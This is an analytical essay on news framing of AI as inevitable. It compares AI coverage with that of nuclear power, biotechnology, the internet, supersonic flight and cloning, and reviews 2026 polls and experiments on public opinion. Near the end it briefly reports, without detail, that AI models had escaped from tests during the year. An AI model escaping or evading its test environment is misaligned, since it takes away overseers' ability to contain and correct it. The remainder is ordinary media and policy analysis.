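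Recent progress strongly supports the claim about capability. Todd's comparison of forecasts with results shows that most people who doubted it in 2025 were wrong. The claim about adoption is harder to assess, because adoption depends on prices, laws and the habits of millions of buyers as well as on what the software can do. Hinton's advice about radiologists overlooked these kinds of factors. Even if both claims are correct, neither shows that policy is powerless.

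To see why, imagine two countries in 2035. In both, software finds tumours better than any radiologist, and every hospital uses it. In the first country, hospitals bought it in 2027 and used it to replace radiologists. A single company sells it, charges whatever it likes and accepts no responsibility for mistakes. The second country required independent trials, so its hospitals started four years later. Its law makes companies pay for the tumours their programs miss, its health service owns a program, and its hospitals use the software to check radiologists' work. AI is equally capable and widespread in both countries. They differ in pace, direction and how they share out the gains because they chose different policies.

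A fatalist could reply that the second country is unrealistic because lobbyists or foreign competitors would have defeated its laws. That might be true, but it is a claim about politics and trade. It needs evidence about lobbying and competition, which a graph of rising test scores can't provide.

The claim that every hospital will use the program does seem to exclude one policy, a lasting ban. But predicting that nobody will ban the program doesn't imply that nobody could. A pollster may be certain that the governing party will hold a safe seat, but the voters there still have a choice. If they read often enough that they have none, some may stay at home, which is roughly how Green and his co-authors think hype entrenches AI.

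Open-ended inevitability falls somewhere between these claims. A newspaper that treats only AI's direction as undecided can still report on liability, privacy or taxation, but it tends to leave out the possibility of doing without AI in some part of life, or of waiting.

### The same story in two framings

A short invented news item shows how a reporter can close off options without stating anything false about the technology.

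> AI will soon read most of the region's chest X-rays. Three of its twelve hospitals have bought a program that finds 80 of every 100 tumours, and the other nine will have to follow by 2028 or fall behind. "This is coming whether we like it or not," said the company's head of research. The region's 140 radiologists are already asking how to retrain.

Another reporter could cover the same events like this:

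> Three of the region's twelve hospitals have bought a program that reads chest X-rays, and the other nine have until 2028 to decide whether to buy it. The program finds 80 of every 100 tumours. The company's head of research expects most hospitals to use it. The health minister could make them wait for an independent trial. The law does not specify who pays if the program misses a tumour. The region's 140 radiologists are already asking how to retrain.

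The two reporters agree about the program's accuracy, the number of buyers and the company's forecast. The second, who isn't hostile to the program, looked up the minister's powers and the law on liability, which the first did not.

| Option | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ruled out | Not mentioned, though each hospital may refuse |
| Delay | Ruled out | Raised |
| Licensing | Not mentioned | Partly raised, since a compulsory trial resembles a licence |
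| Liability | Not mentioned | Raised |
| Public ownership | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Adaptation | Raised | Raised |

Strictly speaking, the first version rules out only a ban and a delay. A hospital that has to buy the program can still insist that the company pay for the program's mistakes, and a regulator can still license it. But readers have to think of these options themselves, because retraining is the only response the reporter offers. Neither reporter considers whether the health service could own such a program, though a short item can't be expected to cover everything.

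Researchers who count these options should distinguish between those an article rules out and those it doesn't mention. It means very little if one story leaves out public ownership, but if 2,000 stories do, it might be because journalists never think of it or because nobody is proposing it. A coder could mark each of the six options as raised, ruled out or absent, and record who raised it or ruled it out. That would also show whether reporters or their sources are saying there is no choice.

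None of the content analyses discussed so far did this. Vicsek and colleagues coded benefits and costs, and Piper and Pearman coded the moral of each story. Zai and colleagues put laws, regulation and public education into a single category. Imbrie and colleagues came closest to coding a single option, because they searched for "ban" and "prohibition" near mentions of AI. But they counted these words as signs of the killer robots frame, so a story about a school's ban on AI homework could have been coded under that frame. A study of one bill or one industry may have coded policy options more carefully, but there is no general figure for how often AI news rules them out.

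### What one company's restraint changes

People who think policy can do little usually argue from competition, which is a stronger argument than saying history is headed that way. If one company holds back a model, they say, its rivals will release theirs, and if one country restricts AI, the work will move to another. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examined more than 1,200 company statements, policy briefs, media items and other texts for *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*. They treat the warning that "someone else will" build it as part of the industry's ideology. They may be right about that, but the warning may also be correct.

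A recent decision by Anthropic shows how strong the argument can be. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure that a model acts as intended). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

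This estimate comes from a model and must depend on assumptions about what everyone else does in the meantime. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research. The figure covers only the training delay, not the two further measures Amodei announced: a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve, and a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Slowing AI development worldwide wasn't the stated purpose, and six weeks of extra work on security could be worthwhile even if rivals use the time to catch up.

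Still, the estimate is probably of the right order, and a newspaper would mislead its readers if it reported that the delay had slowed AI substantially, or just as much if it concluded that nothing can slow AI down. The estimate concerns one company that delayed one stage of its work. If all the leading developers stopped for six weeks, the effect would presumably be far larger, because nobody would be left to overtake them. Competition is therefore a reason to doubt that one actor's restraint will work and to want rules that apply to everyone. Amodei drew the same conclusion in July 2026, when he joined the call for a coordinated slowdown.

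A fatalist can reasonably reply that rival companies and governments would have to agree to slow research, and each would have to be able to check that the others were complying. A government that expects its rivals to cheat may prefer not to start. If every attempt at agreement failed for this reason, policy could not slow the most advanced research in practice, even if it could in theory. That is a serious possibility, but it is a prediction about negotiations, and reporters can ask the people involved how they are going.

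### What one state's restriction changes

The argument from competition is much weaker for how people use AI in a particular place. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A Chinese company with better driverless cars could not have undone California's decision by running them in Shanghai.

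The restriction was narrow. Waymo's cars stayed on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, and the company had already paused its freeway rides once that year. The restriction changed where a widely used AI product could operate, though it didn't make driverless cars less capable and may not last. An article that week presenting the spread of driverless cars as unstoppable would have been visibly wrong.

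California may have been wrong to bar Waymo's cars from freeways. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an obvious interest in that figure, but if its cars are also safer on freeways, keeping them off could lead to more injuries. Waymo also says that nobody was hurt in the incidents that led to the bar. Journalists can avoid presenting AI as inevitable without favouring restrictions, by reporting that the state had a choice and may have made a bad one.

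The two cases suggest that a reporter should ask who is trying to restrain what. One company can do little about how fast the most advanced AI develops worldwide, but a state can decide within days what a vehicle may do on its roads, and a town can vote on a data centre. Most of the questions that interest readers fall between these extremes, including what schools buy, whom the courts hold responsible for errors, and whether a health service keeps its radiologists. Foreign competition affects some of these a little, but it doesn't settle them.

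### Whether anyone manufactured it

Some critics go further and say that the industry manufactured the idea that AI is inevitable. "Manufactured" can mean that people call AI inevitable because they want others to stop objecting, or that several people agree on the message. It can also mean only that many people say the same thing for their own reasons and the public comes to believe it.

Repeated claims that AI is inevitable are easy to find. Four governments with rival interests described AI in similar terms, probably without coordinating. Tacheva and colleagues observe that both critics and supporters call AI unstoppable. Some of those critics want to stop it, so they gain nothing by convincing people that it can't be stopped. Newsrooms also have their own motives. Research cited by Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin found that Associated Press staff could justify a project and get resources for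 it more easily if they called it an AI project.

Coordination within a company is also easy to demonstrate. Leonardi and Jackson asked the merged companies' public relations departments for their "pillar messages", the points that everyone was supposed to make. Any large organisation has these, so they are hardly scandalous. Coordination between companies would be more serious, but similar language doesn't prove it, because firms that sell similar products will describe the future in similar ways. Shared talking points would be better evidence, as would contracts that pay people to deliver the message. Build American AI's payments to influencers would qualify if the terms included presenting AI as unavoidable.

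Intent is the hardest to establish. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, said that some customers weren't on computers or shopping online "yet". Leonardi and Jackson describe his remarks as "purposefully filled" with that word. But someone who sincerely, and correctly, expected everyone to shop online would also have said "yet". Many people at AI companies are in the same position. They have seen capabilities improve faster than outsiders expected, and they may go from saying "it will get better" to saying "nobody can do anything about it" without meaning to deceive. Only private documents or testimony could show that an executive knew the difference and deliberately conflated the two claims.

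Leonardi and Jackson accept that leaders' public stories can control people "whether intended or not", so an article can mislead readers about their choices even if everybody quoted in it is sincere. Intent matters mainly for what critics can fairly say. Present evidence supports saying that vendors benefit from the idea that AI is inevitable, and that vendors, governments and journalists all help to spread it. To accuse vendors of inventing the idea together, a critic would need documents that nobody seems to have produced. Reporters can avoid repeating the idea without such proof. When an executive says that AI is coming to hospitals, they can ask which hospitals have refused it, and why.

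## How earlier technologies were covered

It is too early to check most claims that AI's spread is inevitable. But people made similar claims about several earlier technologies, and enough time has passed to compare the coverage with what happened. Some of those technologies spread roughly as their promoters had promised, while others stalled or governments stopped them.

### Nuclear power and the idea of progress

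In the 1950s Americans heard that nuclear reactors would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and a Disney children's book called the atom "our friend". In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced the coverage that followed in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. They sorted it into "packages", each made up of a frame and the metaphors and slogans that usually go with it. Until about 1970 the progress package had almost no competition. It presented nuclear power as part of "society's commitment to technological development and economic growth". People feared the atom, but they connected that fear with bombs and saw reactors as its peaceful use.

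A reporter who doubted the claims made for nuclear power had few people to call. The US government had classified much of the early technical information, and most people with practical experience of reactors were promoting them. Even the electricity companies that bought reactors relied on the vendors' technical judgement, and hardly any campaign groups followed the subject.

In October 1966 some of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit, and the national news paid little attention. When a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the accident led the news for days. The second accident was more alarming, because the reactor was much larger and the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. But reporters in 1979 also had critics to call and several ready-made accounts of what was wrong with nuclear power. Environmentalists and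 dissenting scientists had developed most of these accounts during the 1970s, while supporters of nuclear power had gained a new argument from the oil embargo of 1973. The table lists Gamson and Modigliani's packages, and its last column is an inference about where each one leads.

| Package | How it presented nuclear power | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | A step in economic and technical development | Build more reactors |
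| Energy independence | Protection against foreign oil producers | Build more reactors |
| Soft paths | Part of a wasteful, centralised way of life | Save energy and use the sun |
| Public accountability | A business that doesn't answer to the public | Regulate it or take control of it |
| Not cost effective | A bad investment | Stop paying for it |
| Runaway | A force that people released and can't control | None |
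| Devil's bargain | Real benefits now, at a terrible price later | None that is clear |

The "runaway" package is against nuclear power, but it leaves readers as little choice as the "progress" package did, because it presents the technology as impossible to undo.

Big Think's *Going Nuclear* quotes an account in which public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting Three Mile Island. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The magazine wrote that year that opponents' complaints about safety "had lacked credibility" before the accident, and that people had accepted some risk as inevitable in an advanced industrial society. The accident mainly led people to take existing criticism more seriously.

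### Whether the news turned the public against reactors

Many supporters of nuclear power blamed the press for the industry's troubles after the accident at Three Mile Island. Cohen and Lichter noted in *Nuclear Power* (1983) that nobody had ordered a new American plant since the accident, although most scientific experts still supported the technology. They put much of the blame on the growing influence of activists, concerned citizens and especially the mass media. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a similar argument by the journalist Henry Fairlie, who thought "scare coverage" had almost paralysed nuclear power in America "as in no other nation". Nobody died in the accident, and an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby in the following six years.

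Opinion polls offer a way to test this. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls. The polling firm Harris had regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979 as the accident left the headlines, then fell again when a presidential commission published its report in late October. Opponents led in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters were ahead by 12 points, but opposition was still 7 points higher than before the accident.

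These swings fit a theory by the sociologist Alan Mazur. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as writing that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". If Mazur is right, even balanced coverage makes people more worried, and they become less worried as coverage declines.

But the theory doesn't explain why opinion had started to change before the accident. Supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one a few years earlier, but by only two to one in October 1978. In the same October poll, 56 per cent of people opposed a plant in their own community and 35 per cent accepted one, a sharp reversal of previous results. When another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had barely changed. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points between October and the week after the accident, when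 coverage was at its height.

The wording of poll questions affected measured opposition more than the accident did. Pollsters could move opposition by 40 points by changing how much reassurance about safety a question contained. As many as three-quarters of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15 to 20 per cent wanted to close all existing ones. A politician could have found public support for almost any policy between those two.

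Gamson and Modigliani had a better explanation than Mazur or the industry's defenders. They treated the news and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side. Readers interpret a story using what they already know from experience and conversation, and journalists pick up ideas already circulating among their readers. Coverage and opinion can then change together for years without one simply causing the other. The polls fit this explanation, since doubts about local plants were common before the accident led newspapers to print them.

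Financial problems also contributed greatly to the industry's decline. According to FAIR, a media watchdog that is critical of nuclear power, electricity companies were already running up huge debts on reactors before 1979. The business magazine *Forbes* called the programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history" in 1985. Fairlie's claim that only America was paralysed is also wrong. Austrians voted in November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, never to switch on a reactor they had already built.

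Nuclear policy had also come back into dispute before the accident. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors. In 1976 California barred new plants until the country had an approved way to dispose of their waste. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) gives a general explanation for such reversals. Enthusiasm for a technology leads governments to create institutions that favour its industry. Those institutions outlast the enthusiasm by decades, until opponents change the public's image of the industry and take the dispute to more receptive officials. Pesticides and tobacco followed a similar course. These examples can't show how often such reversals happen, however, because Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain how powerful industries lose.

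The progress frame eventually came back. Big Think dates its return to 2001, under President George W. Bush. Around then, FAIR complained that news organisations were calling nuclear power cheap and clean. When Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016, public relations staff presented the repeal as progress, and they and their allies dominated the newspaper stories. Journalists explained that they had considered the repeal a non-issue.

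### Biotechnology and the contaminated taco shells

American coverage of biotechnology began in the same way but changed much less. In *Biotechnology and the American Media* (2002), Matthew Nisbet and Bruce Lewenstein analysed articles in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and found that they most often framed biotechnology in terms of scientific progress and economic prospects. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (2007), in its review of earlier research, describes reporting on genetically modified crops as positive at first and more negative in the late 1990s, while medical biotechnology seems to have been covered more favourably. AI coverage is also more favourable when it concerns medicine.

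Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, attribute the long calm to where officials made decisions. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California feared that Congress might legislate, so they asked the National Institutes of Health to oversee their experiments instead. Agencies made most of the later decisions, with scientists and companies as their main advisers. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed a hormone that makes cows give more milk, it ruled that it could not consider social or economic effects. A farmer's prediction that the hormone would ruin small dairies therefore had no bearing on the agency's decision, and a reporter covering the decision had little reason to call the farmer.

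Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, tried to break this pattern in 2000. He suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved for animals but not for people, was getting into human food. His coalition of campaign groups had a laboratory test some taco shells, and it found StarLink in them. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive and chose Marc Kaufman of *The Washington Post*, who checked the claim with government scientists and published it on 18 September. The story was true, and Kraft recalled the shells four days later. Bohlen had given Kaufman an information subsidy as useful as any company's.

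The StarLink episode cost the corn's developer an estimated $100 million, and three of the executives responsible lost their jobs, but it had very little effect on American policy or public concern. In December reporters learned that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of contamination since 1997. This could have become a political scandal, but editors mostly left the subject to business and science reporters, and the disputed presidential election was taking up most of the attention. Bohlen's health warning turned out to be weaker than his evidence of contamination. The Centers for Disease Control later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

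Opinion coverage also remained mostly favourable to the industry. Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, publicised a count of 40 opinion articles about modified food in 11 newspapers and three magazines between September 1999 and August 2001, a period that includes roughly the first year after the StarLink discovery. In that count, 31 articles were classified as favourable and 7 as critical, and the other two argued for labels. The group wanted more critical articles, so someone with other views should repeat the count.

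In Europe, consumer, labour and environmental groups had more influence over the rules, and by 1998 the European Union had in effect stopped imports of American modified crops. Nisbet and Huge suggest that wider participation and more dramatic coverage reinforce each other. That is plausible, though Europeans had another reason to distrust food regulators. In 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease.

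### Promoters who were right about the internet

A comparison limited to disappointing or controversial technologies would be unfair to people who promote new technology. The internet is the clearest case of a technology that did what its promoters said it would. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll told *Newsweek*'s readers that online databases would not replace newspapers, and made fun of the idea of buying books over the internet. Enthusiasts gave readers a better idea than Stoll did of what daily life would be like in 20 years. About half of American adults were online by 2000 and 93 per cent by 2021, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

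In *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues classified 171,488 news items about 916 companies from 1996 to 2000 as good, bad or neutral. Half were internet companies that had recently sold shares to the public, and the rest were similar companies in other industries. The internet companies received more coverage, which was more positive than coverage of the other companies while share prices were rising and more negative once they fell.

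The timing of the coverage could mean that the press inflated the bubble or that reporters were following the market. Between January 1997 and the peak in March 2000, internet shares gained 1,646 percentage points more than the others. The researchers estimated that differences in coverage explained only 2.9 per cent of that gap. The business press was too enthusiastic, but its coverage doesn't seem to have been the main reason investors paid so much.

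Many of the experts quoted in coverage of the dot-com boom had a conflict of interest. Analysts at investment banks recommended shares in their banks' clients, and emails obtained by New York's attorney general showed that some had privately disparaged shares they were recommending. Regulators then required analysts to disclose such conflicts, including in public appearances. The crash led regulators to revisit policy on who may give financial advice, but it hardly changed policy on the internet itself. Questions about what online companies could do with people's information returned later under the name "big data".

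### Big data and nanotechnology

*A Model of Frame Categories* compared British news about big data and generative AI by searching for words associated with each frame. Graves-Sandriman found that the most common frame for big data was its vast size, which appeared in 35 per cent of 248 articles published between 2011 and 2023. Words presenting the technology as revolutionary appeared in 32 per cent of the big data articles and 64 per cent of 240 articles about generative AI. Part of this difference may be due to timing, because the AI articles all come from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, when excitement may have been at its peak, while the big data figure is an average over twelve years.

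The AI articles also mentioned concerns much more often than benefits, while the big data articles mentioned both about equally. This is evidence against the idea that reporters greet each new technology with more enthusiasm than the last. Still, a close reading of 40 of the articles found little criticism of the companies involved.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, examined 836 articles in English and 826 in Spanish, most of them from 2019 to 2024. The business stories in the English collection described "chatbot wars" and an AI race, and much of this coverage relied on press releases and sponsored articles. The stories often blurred the line between big data and AI. Paganoni and Becerra think this looks like rebranding, perhaps to drop the name "big data", which people had come to associate with privacy breaches.

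They describe the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 as the turning point for big data's reputation, though the articles they studied all date from after the scandal, so they can't compare coverage before and after it. The scandal came from reports in *The Observer* and *The New York Times* that a political consultancy had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their knowledge. Some coverage also credited the firm with the power to manipulate voters through their personalities. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm's methods were mostly ordinary and that its own staff had doubted some of them. The violation of privacy was real, but many critics had believed the firm's sales pitch, which is what Vinsel meant by criti-hype.

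The scandal did not cause the most important change in the law either. The European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation two years earlier, in 2016. As with reactors, officials were acting on a problem before it became a famous news story.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, prompted a smaller version of the same argument. Graves-Sandriman cites a 2009 study by Weaver, Lively and Bimber that identified four frames in news about it: progress, regulation, conflict and generic risk. In Britain, Prince Charles's worries in 2003 led to stories about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed everything. A year later, the country's leading scientific and engineering academies advised regulators to concentrate instead on a real concern, the possible toxicity of very small particles.

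### Technologies that governments stopped

After Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, supporters of an American supersonic airliner argued that if the United States didn't build a faster aircraft, its airlines would have to buy a foreign one. Similar arguments are now common about AI. President Kennedy committed the United States to the project in 1963. The next year, the government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding the aircraft in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973.

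Concorde did fly, as supporters of an American supersonic airliner had warned, but for 27 years it had to slow down before it crossed the American coast. The decision not to build an American aircraft could not prevent foreign competition, but the ban on civil supersonic flight over land survived it. The ban had lasted more than 50 years when President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025.

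The press helped by giving the opponents an audience. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, ran a campaign against the sonic boom, buying newspaper advertisements and publishing a handbook of arguments. But people in Oklahoma City did not need reporters to tell them about the booms, because they had heard them and felt their windows shake. Opponents of AI seldom have evidence that so many people can experience on the same day.

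The press raised the alarm about human cloning before it existed. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and coverage quickly moved to the possibility of cloning people. Many commentators assumed that somebody would do it even if it was illegal. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later made it a crime. Nisbet and Huge note that in the United States little of this attention spread to genetically modified crops, although both stories were about genetic engineering.

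The press also gave credulous coverage to people who claimed to have broken the taboo on human cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company connected with a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby. News organisations around the world reported the claim, but the company never produced evidence for it.

Cloning was an unusually easy technology to stop. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, a failure rate that no doctor could defend in people, and no large industry depended on cloning children. AI has no comparable failure rate, and a large industry depends on it. The cloning bans show that a public decision can stop a technology that was predicted to be unstoppable, but they offer little evidence of how hard it would be to restrict a profitable one.

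### What is new about AI

The table summarises the cases. Some entries rest on counts, but the descriptions of who spoke are mostly impressions, because few of these studies counted sources as researchers have since done for AI.

| Technology | Prominent voices | Leading frame at first | What prompted criticism | What happened to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Officials and vendors, then also critics | Progress | Environmentalists and dissenting scientists, then Three Mile Island | Reopened from 1974 |
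| Crop biotechnology, US | Scientists, regulators and companies | Scientific and economic progress | New studies and a trade dispute, then StarLink | Hardly changed |
| Nanotechnology | Scientists and companies | Progress | Fears of "grey goo", then research on particles | Regulators mostly adapted existing rules |
| Internet | Executives and bank analysts | Business opportunity | The fall in share prices from 2000 | New rules for analysts |
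| Big data | Companies that used or sold it | Size and revolution | Breaches of privacy, above all Cambridge Analytica | Stricter privacy law, in Europe before the scandal |
| Supersonic airliners, US | Government and manufacturers, then campaigners | National competition | Sonic booms | Funding ended, then a ban over land |
| Human cloning | Scientists, ethicists and politicians | Ethical alarm | The birth of Dolly | Bans in many countries |
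| AI | Company staff and scientists with a stake | Benefits for business and science | Failures and bias, then the abuses and fears that followed ChatGPT | Undecided |

Reactor vendors and government laboratories once had almost all the expertise on nuclear reactors, but the American government had paid for much of it and employed many of the experts. With AI, a few companies employ many of the leading specialists and also own the computers needed to train the most advanced models. Professors who disagreed with the Atomic Energy Commission could at least work through the same physics, whereas professors today can't afford to train a model to check a vendor's account of its next one.

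AI is also harder for outsiders to inspect than most of the earlier technologies. Bohlen needed only taco shells and a laboratory to expose a failure by a company and its regulators. Anyone can question a chatbot that is on sale, and researchers have found many faults that way. They can't do this with an unreleased model, and they usually can't see what data any model learned from. The closest precedent is the classified reactor research of the 1950s, and coverage in that period was nearly all favourable.

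Vendors' warnings about their own products are the most unusual feature of AI coverage. Electricity companies did not tell reporters that nuclear reactors might kill everyone. Paganoni and Becerra found that the voices of major technology leaders often shaped stories about extinction, including coverage of the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They suspect that the letter was partly a bid for self-regulation. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a precedent, since the scientists there gave a sincere warning and also kept the decision away from Congress, although most of them had nothing to sell.

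In most of the earlier cases, coverage became more critical when reporters found new sources, such as a dissenting engineer or an environmentalist with a laboratory report. A reporter who wants to write critically about AI can instead get alarming quotes from the same companies whose product launches they cover.

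## What the coverage does to public opinion and regulation

Vendors' announcements prompt a large share of AI news, and many of the people reporters quote work for vendors. Yet most Americans don't like AI, and they have become warier as it has improved. Either the industry's part in the news persuades fewer people than its critics fear, or something else outweighs its effect.

### How wary Americans are

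In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys from this year, each with a different question. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Roser used only surveys with random samples, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited adults was almost six to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in November 2021, though Pew introduced the topic of AI slightly differently then.

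This autumn's polls are more about speed and danger. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults chose that answer in late September, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser infers from this that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is fair if the risk can be small, since people also worry about house fires they don't expect to happen.

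The share of people who want to slow AI down depends on what pollsters ask. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

| Poll, September 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good | 55% said yes |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% said too fast |
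| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Which of four courses AI companies should take | 47% chose slowing down, 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate safety |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Whether to require independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% said yes |

Politicians could cite these results for or against a pause, since 77 per cent chose slowing or stopping but only 30 per cent wanted to stop, even temporarily. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly summarised its own September poll as support for slowing AI development but not for ending it. The safety standards had the most support, although respondents were warned that they might cause delay.

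The AP-NORC poll also suggests that talk of a race with China has had limited success in persuading the public. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly under half gave the same priority to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

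### Why the industry's news hasn't won people over

Part of the answer may be that the news is less flattering than critics claim. Piper and Pearman found that big North American newspapers are more negative about AI than newspapers elsewhere, and opinion differs between regions in a similar way. Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), reports that worry was high in Western countries.

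Negative coverage and public concern therefore tend to go together, but the coverage may not cause the concern. North American papers are negative about most subjects, and a general distrust of institutions could affect both reporters and readers. Tone also can't be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of the North American stories were not negative, yet only 9 per cent of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI.

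Distrust of the people quoted is a more promising explanation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. An executive who appears in half of a newspaper's AI stories may decide what they are about but convince few readers. Some executives also give readers reasons to worry. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown, so a reader who trusted the industry might want one too.

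Americans may also be judging AI from experience. In June, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reported that American adults had a negative view of AI even though they were using it more than ever. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries, with Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. These findings count against the common hope that people will stop worrying about AI once they have tried it. But they don't show that using AI makes anyone afraid of it, because most of the worry could come from people who don't use it every day.

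The influence of experience on people's opinions is hard to separate from that of news. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7," he said. He was describing a future he expects, and the news may well have helped him picture it. If so, coverage that treats driverless trucks as certain has persuaded him that they are coming without making him want them.

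### What experiments show

Polls can't show how news stories affect people, because people who are already worried may choose worrying stories. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by randomly assigning who reads which story.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the best-known experiments on AI news to test the complaint, which Bode repeated in September, that stories about extinction distract the public from present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned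 about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

A large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up. A small one might not have. With three experiments and at least three groups in each, the average group had at most 1,200 people. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.04

A single experiment of that size could therefore miss a distraction effect of two or three percentage points, though three experiments with similar results are more convincing than one.

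The Quinnipiac poll is consistent with their findings. After three weeks of heavy coverage of extinction, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. But even if coverage of extinction doesn't distract readers, it may distract institutions, and an experiment with headlines can't detect that. A person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a legislative committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction has not held one on bias.

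News in general seems to affect what people talk about more than what they think. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White arranged for 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on chosen policy subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the extra social media posts on each subject came to about 63 per cent of a normal day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts moved only about 2 percentage points towards the view in the articles. People who post about politics are not typical of the public, but if the same pattern holds for AI, a vendor can get millions of people to discuss its new model without persuading many of them to like it.

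Opinion was also fairly stable this year. In March, 55 per cent of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By late September, after models had escaped from tests and Jacob Coxon's resignation had led the news, the figure was 53 per cent, well within sampling error. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern, but the two polls asked about different things. Someone can become more afraid of what AI might do to humanity without changing what they expect from it at work or at school.

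### Whether inevitability breeds resentment

Hoes and Gilardi varied how good or bad the headlines made AI look, not whether the headlines presented it as inevitable, so their results can't show whether claims of inevitability make people resigned or angry.

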